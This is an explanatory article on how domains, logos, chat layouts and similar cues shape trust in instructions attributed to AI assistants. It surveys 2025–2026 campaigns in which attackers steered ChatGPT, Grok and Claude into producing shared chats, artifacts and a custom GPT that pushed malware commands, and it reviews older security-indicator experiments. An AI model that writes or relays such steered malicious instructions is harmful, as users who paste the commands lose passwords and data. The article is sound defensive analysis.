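# How domains, logos and avatars affect trust in instructions from AI

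## What is an incidental authenticity cue?

Few people can test a practical instruction from an AI assistant, such as which file to delete or which command to run, before they follow it, so they often judge it by what surrounds it. For example, someone whose laptop is running out of space might search the web and find cleaning advice laid out as a ChatGPT conversation, on the real ChatGPT domain owned by its developer, OpenAI. They see that the domain is correct, conclude that the advice is sound, and paste the command it gives into a command window. But OpenAI lets users publish conversations on that domain, so a correct domain doesn't show that the advice is sound. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, from the security firm Huntress, describes a Mac user who trusted such a page in December 2025 and installed password-stealing software.

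The domain in that example is an incidental authenticity cue, a signal near an instruction that suggests the instruction is genuine but does not verify its content or author. Padlocks, logos, avatars and lists of citations can also be incidental cues. Such a cue can be accurate. In the example, the reader learned something true about who runs the site, but it had no bearing on what the command would do. An AI-issued instruction is a step that a text tells its reader to take, where an AI system wrote the text or appears to have written it. Some of these texts do not come from an AI.

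A provenance signal, by contrast, is meant to show who or what produced a piece of content and whether anyone altered it afterwards. Even a perfect one doesn't show whether the content is good. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who wrote a text from what supports it, and argues that a "made with AI" label addresses only who wrote it.

"Incidental authenticity cue" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, and no single field studies the subject. Browser researchers test padlocks and warnings, communication scholars study credibility, engineers study trust in automation, and economists study signalling. Many of their experiments involve no AI and no instructions, so a finding about online shoppers, for example, needs a separate argument before it can be applied to someone an AI has told to paste a command.

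### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means acting on what an AI says. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because they lack the time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

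*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in a language model's scholarly answers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model with these annotations than without them (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A sample that small could easily miss a modest change in behaviour, but the result is reason enough not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of what people will do.

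Calibrated trust matches the reliability of the thing trusted. Lee and See call excess trust "overtrust" and insufficient trust "distrust", and they also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability; someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Experimenters often measure a similar ability, telling good advice from bad, with signal detection statistics. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system instead of the whole. The trust of the reader with the full laptop lacked specificity. Months of good answers may well have justified trusting the model, but the reader was wrong to extend that trust to everything on the same site.

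Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people are more prone to this sort of mistake with chatbots than with industrial machinery. Factory operators learn a machine's limits through training and then watch it perform. Chatbot users quickly come to trust a system because of its fluent language, sociable manner and smooth interface, none of which demonstrates reliability. The essay is conceptual and offers no new measurements, but it usefully distinguishes the trust people feel from how trustworthy a system is.

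### What each cue certifies

The table sets what each cue can establish against what a reader may take from it.

| Cue | What it certifies | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The page comes from a site that the domain's owner controls | The owner wrote or checked the text |
| Padlock | The browser has a secure connection to the site | The site is honest and its instructions are safe |
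| Logo | Nothing by itself, since anyone can copy an image | The company stands behind the page |
| Avatar | Somebody chose this picture for the assistant | A knowledgeable and accountable being is giving the advice |
| Check mark | Whatever the issuer tested before granting it; nothing, if the page's author drew it | Somebody has checked the content |
| Citation list | The text comes with references | The sources exist and support the instruction |
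| Chat layout | The page has the format of a conversation with an assistant | The assistant gave this advice in answer to an honest question |

The domain comes closest to proof of identity. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, from the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, treat the registrable domain (roughly, the name an organisation registers) as the part of an address that usually matters for a user's security. That is right for a browser, which has to tell one site from another, but the domain doesn't show who wrote a given page on the site. Readers need to know who the author is when a site has a lot of user-generated content, which the platform hosts but its users wrote or arranged.

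A padlock is a security indicator, an interface element meant to inform a decision about safety or identity. It is a positive indicator because it marks something as secure, whereas a warning marks danger. The padlock refers only to the connection, and a phishing site can have a secure connection too. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), and only 11% said the padlock meant connection security and nothing else.

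Citations are in principle more substantial than a small icon because readers can follow them. However, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references from nine conversational AI systems and found that current designs often reduce references to static decoration. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers that came with references, even when the model had invented the sources or they were irrelevant. Trust typically fell once people looked the references up and found them wrong.

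The chat layout has its own row because it affects trust separately from the domain. In its account of the Mac infection, Huntress says the attacker exploited both trust in the platform and trust in the format. The page was at a familiar address, and its numbered steps and boxed commands made it look like thousands of harmless conversations.

### Who wrote the instruction?

The value of a correct domain as a cue depends on how the text got there, and nearly the same screen can appear in three different situations.

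In a reader's own session, the reader rather than a stranger chooses the question and the model writes the reply, so the domain, logo and layout correctly identify the system that produced the text. The reply can still be wrong or even dangerous, and a model that searches the web may repeat text from pages that strangers wrote.

A shared chat is a conversation with an AI assistant that a user has published at a public address on the provider's own domain. The model produced the replies and the provider hosts them, but somebody else wrote the prompts and could steer the conversation until it contained the instruction they wanted. The recipient may see little of this. According to OpenAI's help page *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, links to shared conversations are anonymous by default, and a user can share a single reply without the rest of the conversation, including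 the prompts that produced it. When recipients continue a shared conversation, ChatGPT creates a separate private conversation in their own account, so a discussion that a stranger began can look like their own.

An imitation page copies the assistant's logo, colours and layout onto a site that the provider does not run. A person may have written every word of it. The domain is the cue that reveals the fraud to a reader who checks it carefully.

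OpenAI advises people to confirm that a link uses the ChatGPT domain and comes from a trusted sender. Checking the domain exposes imitation pages, but every shared chat uses the real domain, including harmful ones, so only the advice about the sender helps with shared chats. OpenAI does not intend search engines to index shared links, but anyone who has a link can pass it on, and a reader who finds one through a search has no sender to check.

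### Why people use cues at all

Donath (2011) explains in *Signals, cues and meaning* that people and animals rely on indirect evidence when direct evaluation is too difficult or too dangerous. Her example is a bird that judges whether a butterfly is poisonous by its wing markings, because eating it to find out would be unsafe. A computer command is often both difficult and dangerous to evaluate directly, because most people lack the knowledge to read it and running it to see what happens could do harm.

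*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes how people use mental shortcuts to judge digital media. A cue is anything in the context of use that may trigger a heuristic, which is a rule of judgment such as "experts' statements can be trusted". People are "cognitive misers" who put no more thought into a conclusion than they need to. A feature of the interface presents a cue, and the cue triggers a heuristic. People use the heuristic to estimate the content's quality, and they judge its credibility from that estimate. Much of this happens without awareness, and people then report only that the message felt credible. People use a heuristic only if the cue is on their mind when they decide, and the heuristic is easy to recall and fits the situation.

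MAIN stands for four features of digital media: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Agency, or who or what the source seems to be, bears most directly on instructions from AI. Sundar observed that online sources are unclear because information passes through many hands. A friend might email something from a newsgroup, where another member had posted it from a newspaper's site, which had taken it from a wire service. When nothing else names a source, people tend to treat the machine in front of them as the source. Similarly, a shared chat found through a search could be attributed to the search engine, the provider, the model or the stranger who wrote the prompts, though the stranger is the least visible.

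Several of Sundar's heuristics fit this situation. The authority heuristic leads people to believe content from an official source, the machine heuristic leads them to assume that machines are objective, and the social presence heuristic leads them to respond to a humanlike interface as they would to a social being. An experiment by Sundar and the psychologist Clifford Nass supports the machine heuristic. People read identical online news stories and rated them as better when they believed a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. Stories supposedly chosen by "other users" were rated best of all. Choosing news stories is very different from telling someone what to type, though, and the model is hard to use for prediction. The machine and social presence heuristics can predict opposite responses, and an assistant with a human name and a mechanical layout offers cues for both.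 With so many heuristics available, almost any result can be explained after the fact.

Sundar treats heuristics as generalisations from experience that can serve people well. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed independently in the 1970s, addresses when they do. Its central claim is that a signal stays reliable when honest senders benefit from sending it and those who fake it lose more than they gain.

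*Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) applied the theory to social networking sites and distinguished two classes of signal. An assessment signal is reliable because producing it requires the quality it indicates. For example, only a strong person can lift a 500-pound weight. A conventional signal depends on social agreement. Anyone can buy a siren and drive through traffic as if in an ambulance, but the penalty deters most people. Conventional signals are easy to fake when there is no penalty, as with the age people enter in an online profile.

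Donath's distinction between assessment and conventional signals predates AI assistants but still applies. Publishing on a domain is close to an assessment signal as long as only the domain's owner can do it. A logo or an avatar is a conventional signal because the image is easy to copy, and only the law and the platform's rules discourage copying. The reliability of a check mark depends on how well its issuer polices its use.

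Donath also repeats Zahavi's qualification that costly signals are reliable evidence only of the resource they take to produce. An expensive car guarantees that its owner has money, but not that the owner is attractive, though the owner may hope it suggests both. Similarly, the difficulty of seizing OpenAI's domain guarantees that OpenAI runs the site, but it guarantees nothing about a page that OpenAI lets a stranger fill.

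Signals also become less reliable as imitations become common. Some harmless butterflies evolve the colours of poisonous species, which protects both species while the mimics are rare. Once mimics are common, birds learn that bright wings often mean a good meal, and the colours stop working for either species. Among people this can happen within a few years. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After AI made tailored proposals easy to write, tailoring no longer predicted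 completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

Those employers had money at stake and could learn from many finished and unfinished jobs. Someone who looks up how to clear a disk once a year gets no such feedback. Zhang and colleagues extend the signalling argument to AI-written prose in general, because polished writing once required education and editing but now takes almost no effort. The 81 participants in their study, who had only the text to go on, gave fluent fabrications a mean rating of 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

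### What a familiar domain is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a cue should change a careful reader's judgment of whether a page is harmless. It is the share of harmless pages that have the cue divided by the share of harmful pages that have it. Multiplying the reader's initial odds that the page is harmless by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the cue.

odds after = odds before × (share of harmless pages with the cue ÷ share of harmful pages with the cue)

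As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 web pages offer a command to free up disk space and 20 of them are harmful. The odds that a page is harmless are then 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. Suppose also that a trusted domain hosts 490 of the harmless pages, which is half of them. How strongly the domain indicates that a page is harmless then depends only on how many of the harmful pages it hosts.

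| Share of harmful pages on the trusted domain | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harmless to harmful, given the domain | Chance that the page is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2,450 to 1 | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.25 | about 61 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 1 | 49 to 1 | 2% |
| 80% | 0.625 | about 31 to 1 | 3.2% |

If only 1% of harmful pages are on the domain, attackers can hardly ever publish there, and seeing the domain is excellent evidence that a page is honest. If attackers can publish there and 40% of harmful pages are on the domain, seeing it only raises the odds that a page is honest from 49 to 1 to about 61 to 1. At 50%, the domain provides no evidence either way. Above 50%, it is a mild warning, because attackers favour the domain more than honest publishers do.

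The domain looks the same to readers after attackers become able to publish there. People who learned to rely on it before then will go on acting as if the odds that a command is safe were 2,450 to 1 when they have fallen to 61 to 1, which overstates them by a factor of 40. The starting odds also matter, and attackers can lower them by pushing their pages up the search results. If one page in five near the top is harmful, the odds start at 4 to 1. A domain with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 raises them to 5 to 1, which leaves a one-in-six chance that the command does harm.

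## How have attackers used the real domains of AI services?

Since late 2025, security companies have documented attacks that began on chatgpt.com, grok.com or claude.ai, the real domains of ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. The attackers used features that let any user publish on these sites, rather than breaking into them. They then bought search ads or manipulated search rankings to attract readers.

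Most of these attacks are versions of ClickFix, a deception that presents a fake problem and persuades the victim to run a harmful command as the fix. A common example is a fake test that asks visitors to prove they are human. The command often gets past security software because victims run it themselves (Palmer, 2026, *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*). On AI platforms, attackers could often skip the fake problem because readers already wanted to do something, such as free up space or install a program.

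### The cases, December 2025 to September 2026

The victim in the Huntress case of 5 December 2025 had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Near the top of the results were two shared chats, one on ChatGPT and one on Grok, with the same harmful instructions. Huntress got similar results with several other wordings of the question. The domains and layouts were genuine, but an attacker had set up the conversations. They included false reassurances, such as the promise that the command "does not touch your personal data". Once running, the malware showed a prompt for the Mac's password without the branding of a real macOS dialog, and the victim typed it in.

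Four days later, Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) described a shared chat that posed as a guide to installing Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A Google ad that showed the chatgpt.com domain but not the full address led readers to it. According to Kaspersky, the attackers got ChatGPT to write the guide and then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation. The domain was therefore real and ChatGPT had written the text, but OpenAI had not published it as a guide to its product. The page had one accurate and useful cue, a line above the chat identifying it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and "anonymous". Kaspersky thought a careful user would understand this at once, while someone less familiar with AI might take the neat guide at face value. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT in a separate chat whether to follow the instructions, it answered that they were unsafe.

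By February 2026 attackers were also using Claude's public artifacts, which are pages, charts or small programs that people make with Claude and publish. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* describes an artifact titled "macOS Secure Command Execution", which was advertised on Google to people making ordinary technical searches and had more than 15,600 views. The research group Moonlock Lab found the artifact and announced the discovery on 11 February, according to Objective-See (2026).

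In May the attackers added a false name. Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at the Trendyol Group, reported a shared chat on claude.ai that offered instructions for installing Claude on a Mac and seemed to come from Apple Support. Zscaler's *ClaudeFix* covers a similar campaign from 12 to 19 June, in which a label in the corner of the page read "Shared by Apple Support". Zscaler thinks the attackers probably chose "Apple Support" as their display name. To test whether that was possible for *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), Moonlock's staff opened an account under the same name, met no identity check, and asked Claude to reproduce the attackers' text. Claude added a scam warning at the end, but the platform still created a public link.

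Moonlock believes that the attackers wrote the instructions themselves and had Claude repeat them. If so, even the chat layout was misleading, because it presented a stranger's text as an assistant's advice. The name label was worse than no label because it appeared to identify the source, although Anthropic had not verified the name. Readers could learn more from the "anonymous" label on the Atlas page.

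*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report for the firm Push Security, described a page on chatgpt.com that looked like a service notice rather than a chat. ChatGPT can turn code into a working web page, which users can share. An attacker used this feature to tell visitors that the ChatGPT website was unavailable because of high traffic and that they should download the desktop app. Some visitors had searched for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it, so they probably wanted only to open the site. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, which supplied malware. A reader would naturally have taken the notice for a message from OpenAI, not for advice from a model. A "Show code" button above the notice was one of the few signs that someone else had written it.

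Huntress' *Inside FakeAgent* (2026) describes the July case, in which a Claude artifact imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. People searched Bing for the app and clicked a sponsored link to the real claude.ai domain. The artifact carried Anthropic's standard disclaimer that the content was user-generated and unverified. Its download button sent people to an address that began with "claude.ai" but belonged to a different registrable domain. The artifact led to infections in at least 29 organisations on 21 and 22 July, and had 7,100 page views before Anthropic removed it.

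In September 2026 attackers built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and publish, and named it "Plus 5.6" to make it sound like an official OpenAI model. *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it gave much the same reply whatever people typed, saying that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offering a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a page on Google Sites, Google's website builder, that imitated the Cloudflare security check used by many websites and instructed visitors to run a command. Palmer quotes Huntress's remark that every step used a brand people already trusted. The attackers also loaded their malware with a genuine program signed by Canon, the camera and printer maker.

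A custom GPT follows instructions written by a stranger, who in this case set the answer in advance. The conversation still feels like the user's own session because the user types the questions and the real model answers them.

| Case | Genuine cues | False or misleading cues | Who wrote the text | Where the harmful step was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-space chats, December 2025 | Domain, chat layout | Assurances that the command was safe | ChatGPT and Grok, steered by an attacker | The shared chat itself |
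| Atlas guide, December 2025 | Domain, chat layout, "anonymous" label | Ad and title that suggested an official download | ChatGPT, steered by an attacker | The shared chat itself |
| "Apple Support" chats, May and June 2026 | Domain | Name of the sharer; layout, if Claude only repeated the text | Probably the attackers | The shared chat itself |
| Outage notice, May 2026 | Domain, "Show code" button | The outage and the notice | An attacker | A copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain |
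| Claude artifact, July 2026 | Domain, disclaimer | Design of the download page | An attacker, perhaps with Claude's help | A download from another domain |
| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 | Domain, live chat | Model name, outage, security check | ChatGPT, under an attacker's instructions | A page on Google Sites |

### Five layers of trust

Huntress explained the December infection by five layers of trust:

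- **Search engine:** people expect a search engine to surface useful results and take a high position as an endorsement.
- **Platform:** they know chatgpt.com and grok.com as places to get technical help.
- **Format:** the page had the familiar look of a chat.
- **Content:** the instructions seemed reasonable, because Mac maintenance sometimes does involve typed commands.
- **Habit:** people routinely copy commands from programming forums, Apple's support forums and AI chats.

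Search position, domain and layout are all incidental cues of authenticity. The content layer is different because it concerns the instruction itself, and a reader who understood the command could have recognized the deception. Habit comes from the reader rather than the page, and it has served most people well because most of the commands they copied before worked as intended.

These five reasons for trust overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the domain, the layout and the neat formatting each had a likelihood ratio of 5. If the three cues occurred independently, they would multiply the odds that a page is harmless by 125. But anyone who publishes a shared chat gets all three at once. If the cues always come together, the second and third add nothing and the right multiplier is still 5, so a reader who counts them separately overestimates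 the odds by a factor of 25.

The victim also saw no warning. Macs check downloaded programs, and earlier Mac malware often required victims to override a security message. That check doesn't inspect pasted commands, so anyone who waits for a warning before becoming suspicious would have gone ahead. Huntress stresses that such users are not being careless.

The five layers plausibly explain one incident, but Huntress inferred them from the victim's route and the pages' appearance. It does not report asking the victim which layers mattered. Someone in a hurry with a full disk might have followed the same steps on an unfamiliar blog.

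### Why checking the address fails

The usual advice to check the address works against imitations. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an email that impersonated ChatGPT and led its targets through several legitimate services to a phishing page. The page was in a folder named "ChatGPT" on an unrelated and probably hacked site, so a reader who knew which part of the address to check could have spotted the fake. In August, Microsoft (2026) reported a large group of look-alike domains that a careful check could also have exposed. These domains spread MacSync and AMOS, two families of password-stealing malware that attackers have also spread through shared chats.

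Checking the domain of a shared chat or an artifact gives readers false reassurance. The page really is on claude.ai, but readers need to know who put the text there, and the domain is the same for every author. Someone who follows the advice to check the domain may end up more confident in the page than someone who never looked.

Filters that rate websites by reputation have the same difficulty. Maharaj points out that they treat chatgpt.com and claude.ai as safe because the sites are legitimate. An employer could block a look-alike domain without disrupting anyone's work, but blocking claude.ai would take the assistant away from everyone who uses it for work.

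The rest of the address can help readers recognize user-generated content. Kaspersky notes that links to shared ChatGPT conversations contain the word "share" after the domain. However, the ad for the Atlas guide did not show the full address, and the wording differs between products. The outage notice's address used just "s" instead of "share", and Claude's artifacts have their own path. Readers would have to learn each provider's scheme, unless providers moved this content to a separate domain.

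In the three later cases in the table, the harmful step was on a second site, where the address was wrong. Checking the address again would have exposed the copy of OpenAI's download page. "Plus 5.6" would have been harder to catch this way, because Google Sites is also a real service on a trusted domain, and the message had prepared people for a "backup domain". The genuine first page gave them a reason to accept an unfamiliar second one. Advice to check the address would be better if it told people to check again whenever a page sends them elsewhere, especially before a download.

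Attackers can also influence what a model recommends without publishing anything on the provider's site. Maharaj mentions a campaign, documented by Microsoft, in which attackers manipulated search results and AI chatbots' software recommendations to spread malware that uses victims' graphics processors for mining. Keverenge notes that fake stores appeared in ChatGPT's shopping recommendations earlier in 2026. A person who gets such a recommendation may be in their own session, on the right domain, reading an answer that the model really wrote, so knowing who wrote the text would not help. Kaspersky suggests that readers of a shared chat protect themselves by asking the assistant in a new chat, but this is less effective when the new answer may itself contain the harmful link.

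### What the providers did

Providers have mostly responded by removing pages that researchers reported. Anthropic had removed the July artifact by 22 July, the second day of the infections. It was slower in May, when Moonlock found the malicious chats still online five days after Albayrak's post, although the ads for them seemed to have stopped. The chats that Zscaler reported in June were offline by the time it published.

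Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes a group of attackers who moved to claude.ai in May 2026. After Trend Micro notified Anthropic, the company banned the accounts responsible, disabled the chats and began adding measures against abuse of shared chats. Anthropic has also promised changes to the sharing feature. OpenAI had removed the custom GPT "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, but two days later researchers found another from the same campaign. The December reports from Huntress and Kaspersky mention no response from OpenAI or xAI.

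Malicious pages on AI platforms may last only hours or days before removal, according to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, but can draw many visitors in that time. Removing them also leaves the rest of the operation intact. For example, the download site behind the July artifact was still causing infections in August. That same month, researchers at Cato Networks reported new versions of the December attack that used a fake download of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

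Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid ads. Few people have an honest reason to pay for ads that send strangers to a chat with a command in it, so this filter should produce few false alarms. It would also protect readers who never check anything. Trend Micro also recommends that Google verify advertisers more strictly when their ads link to shared conversations.

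### How many people, and how much the domain contributed

Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' networks, reviewed its casework from 2 July 2025 to 29 June 2026. It had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement and confirmed 34 of them as adversarial activity. Its analysts found four more, one of which was a fake Claude site that delivered malware. Only some of these cases can have involved abuse of real AI domains, because the category also covers attackers who use AI themselves, for example to build malware. By this measure, attacks using real AI domains were rare, at least in the networks Sophos monitors. But the review ended before the July artifact, which reached 29 organisations in two days in Huntress's casework alone.

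Page views suggest a larger audience. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* describes several Claude pages that attackers advertised to people searching for Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software. The pages had about 25,000 views in total, which may include the 15,600 for Moonlock Lab's artifact. AdGuard says it is impossible to know how many of these viewers ran the command. Dividing the 29 organisations in the July case by the 7,100 views would not give an infection rate either, because the views may include repeat visits and researchers, and Huntress would not have seen most infections outside its own customers.

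Palmer reports at least 40 infections related to the "Plus 5.6" campaign. Keverenge writes more precisely that Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected to the Google Sites page but could trace only two of them to the custom GPT. The other victims may have come through the GPT without leaving evidence of it, or they may never have seen a ChatGPT page.

None of these figures measures how much the real domain contributed. Most come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies usually learn of a case because a machine was infected, so people who saw the same page and closed it don't appear in the records. The reports therefore establish that victims saw these cues, but not whether they would have refused the same instruction without them. In the July case, Bing showed the ad for the artifact next to ads for fake download pages on other domains. Huntress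 doesn't report how many people clicked each ad or how many of those installed the file, which would have helped show whether the real domain made a difference.

Trend Micro's figures come closest to a comparison between imitation pages and a genuine AI domain. The attackers it tracked first used imitation download pages on GitLab Pages, a free web hosting service, and switched to shared chats on claude.ai on 6 May. Trend Micro counted 1,899 visits in the 28 days before the switch, about 68 a day, and 631 in the two waves afterwards, which covered 34 days, or about 19 a day. If the genuine domain had been a strong draw by itself, one might have expected traffic to rise.

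But this is weak evidence against the domain's influence. The attackers changed their ads and the countries they reached at the same time, and Trend Micro does not report how much they spent. Its summary calls the visitors "victims", but it counted traffic, not infections. A trusted domain might bring in fewer people and still persuade a larger share of them to run the command.

The attackers evidently thought the move worthwhile, since all the activity that Trend Micro recorded in the final wave was on claude.ai. They may have expected people to trust the domain more, or ad reviewers and security filters to let it through more easily. Only the first reason concerns how readers judge an instruction, and the case reports are not enough to distinguish the two.

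## Do people notice when a security indicator is missing?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a cue better than incident reports can, because a researcher can remove a genuine cue or replace it with a false one and see whether people behave differently. The main experiments date from 2006 to 2020 and mostly concern logging in to websites. Participants typed passwords instead of running commands, none of them dealt with an AI assistant, and many used browsers that no longer exist, so the results are historical. They still matter because a padlock or a correct address can protect people only if they stop when it is missing.

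### Telling real websites from fakes

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university students and staff 19 working websites and asked which were genuine. Seven were genuine and 12 were phishing sites, which imitate a real organisation to collect passwords or card numbers. Participants knew to expect fakes, and judging the sites was their only task, so they probably did better than they would have at home.

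On average, participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly, an error rate of about 40% and slightly worse than the 12 they would have scored by calling every site a fake. The site-by-site results work out to 53% correct on the fakes and 75% on the real sites, so people could tell the two apart, but not well. They were generally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, and only one person, who had no expert knowledge of security, noticed the double v. Seventeen people mentioned the content of the page as a reason for their judgment. Two were impressed by an animated bear, which they said "would take a lot of effort to copy", although copying a video file takes almost no effort. Three people, including an account holder with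 expert knowledge of security, said the address was their main reason for believing the site.

Five of the 22 participants never looked at the address bar or any other part of the browser outside the page, and they got the five lowest scores. So the address helped people who used it, but it also misled them about honest companies. The stockbroker E*Trade ran its real mobile site on another company's domain, with a plain design, and 17 participants called the site a fake.

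### Removing the signs one at a time

People banking at home are usually focused on a task such as paying a bill, rather than on checking for fake sites. So in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) gave 67 customers of one bank small banking tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them read that the doctor worried about password security. After one normal login, software on the laptop made the login page look less secure with each task.

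Schechter and colleagues first removed the padlock and the "https" at the start of a bank's web address, the two signs of an encrypted connection. All 63 participants whose actions the researchers could verify still entered their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts. The researchers caution that this bank had taught its customers to look for something else, so customers of other banks might have paid more attention to the padlock.

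The bank's site-authentication image was a picture that the customer had chosen and that the bank displayed before asking for the password. A simple copy of the site couldn't show the right picture, and the bank repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. For the next task, the researchers replaced the picture with a notice, which contained a spelling mistake, saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of 60 participants, 58 logged in anyway, including 23 of the 25 (92%) who were using their own accounts.

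In the last task, a full-page browser warning advised people to close the site. Of the 57 people, 30 still entered their passwords, including 8 of the 22 who were using their own accounts. The warning stopped far more people than the missing picture had, but it came after two other reasons for suspicion, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference the warning caused.

One participant said he had ignored the warning because he then saw the correct picture. An attacker who relays messages between the customer and the bank can obtain and display that picture, so seeing it doesn't make it safe to enter a password. Several companies had encouraged reasoning like his by telling customers that it did.

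### Why did other studies find more vigilance?

Herzberg and Margulies (2011), in *Forcing Johnny to Login Safely*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion about these images. They studied about 400 students who submitted exercises through a computer science department's website. Most logged in dozens or even hundreds of times, and the researchers occasionally sent them to a fake login page. One group normally had to click on a picture they had chosen before entering a password. These students detected about 60% of the fakes in a standard phishing attack, compared with 20% for students who had no picture.

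The students had good reason to be alert. The researchers offered up to five bonus course points for correctly detecting attacks, and in the third semester they also explained phishing at the first login and deducted points for mistakes. They excluded 26% of the students in the first two semesters for not trying to detect attacks, which must have raised the detection rates. But students without a picture could earn the same bonus, so the incentives alone don't explain the 40-percentage-point gap. Alert students seem to have detected more attacks when they had a picture to check.

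Lee and Bauer (2014), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, tried to work out why the two earlier studies disagreed. They built an imitation bank and recruited 482 people online. Most logged in on five days to report small deposits they received as pay. The login page always told them not to enter a password if they didn't recognise their picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture, and 73% entered their passwords anyway.

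Lee and Bauer assigned participants to 12 versions of the experiment. Herzberg and Margulies had credited much of their success to making people click on the picture, but the click made no significant difference here. When the picture was missing, 74% of people who normally had to click on it logged in, against 75% in the standard version. Doubling the pay and shortening the study had no significant effect either. Another version included a message that bank websites were under attack and that anyone with a compromised account would lose their pay. Slightly fewer people who read it logged in (68%), but the difference from the standard version wasn't significant. With only about 40 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

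Making the picture blink produced the only significant improvement, reducing the share who logged in to 57%. This may well have been luck, because even if none of the 11 variations had any effect, there would still be a roughly 40% chance that at least one comparison would pass the test Lee and Bauer used. A version that combined blinking, clicking and a picture supplied by the participant did no better than the standard one.

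People's accounts of what they looked at were a poor guide to what they did. In the standard version, fewer than 8% agreed that they had not looked at the picture before entering their password, but 75% entered it when the picture was missing.

Results were better on phones. Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015), in *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*, gave people at a Swiss university an imitation banking app to use for a week. In three of the four groups, the login screen showed a photo the user had picked from their own gallery. On the seventh day, the app simulated an attack with a fake login screen that left out the photo, showed a different one, or displayed a message that the photo couldn't appear because of technical problems. Of the 165 people with a photo, 82 refused to log in. The differences between the three kinds of attack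 were not statistically significant.

None of the 56 people in the fourth group, who had no photo, detected the attack, but their fake screen was an exact copy of the real one, so nothing on it could have revealed the attack. Marforio and colleagues still treat this result as evidence that photos help. The more informative result is that half of the people with a photo withheld their login details, a far higher share than in the bank study of 2007.

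| People and setting | What they knew about attacks | Share who held back or detected the fake |
|---|---|---|
| 25 bank customers using their own accounts in a classroom | The bank's usual instruction to check the picture | 8% |
| Computer science students on their department's website, over three semesters | Researchers would simulate attacks and reward detection | 60% |
| 482 people online with an imitation bank, for two to five days | An instruction on each login page to check the picture | 27% |
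| 165 people at a university with an imitation banking app, for a week | An instruction, when they installed the app, to check the photo | 50% |

Perhaps a missing picture mainly alerts people who already expect an attack. That would explain why it helped the computer science students, and why adding a click didn't help people who just wanted to report a deposit. It doesn't explain the phone result, because nobody had told those participants to expect an attack. Marforio and colleagues suggest that a picture stands out more on a phone because the screen shows little else, but they didn't test this. Choosing a personal photo is a less likely explanation for the phone result. In the online bank study, 82.5% of the people who had uploaded their own picture logged in without it, a slightly higher share than with the standard version.

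Even people who notice that something is missing may continue. In a questionnaire after the phone experiment, 54% of the respondents who had used a photo said they had noticed something unusual at the last login, and 36% of those had logged in anyway. Some said they had nothing to lose in a test. Others thought the missing photo was an ordinary software fault, a mistake people could also make outside the laboratory. The outage notices on ChatGPT pages in 2026 also relied on people expecting software to break often.

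### A company name in the address bar

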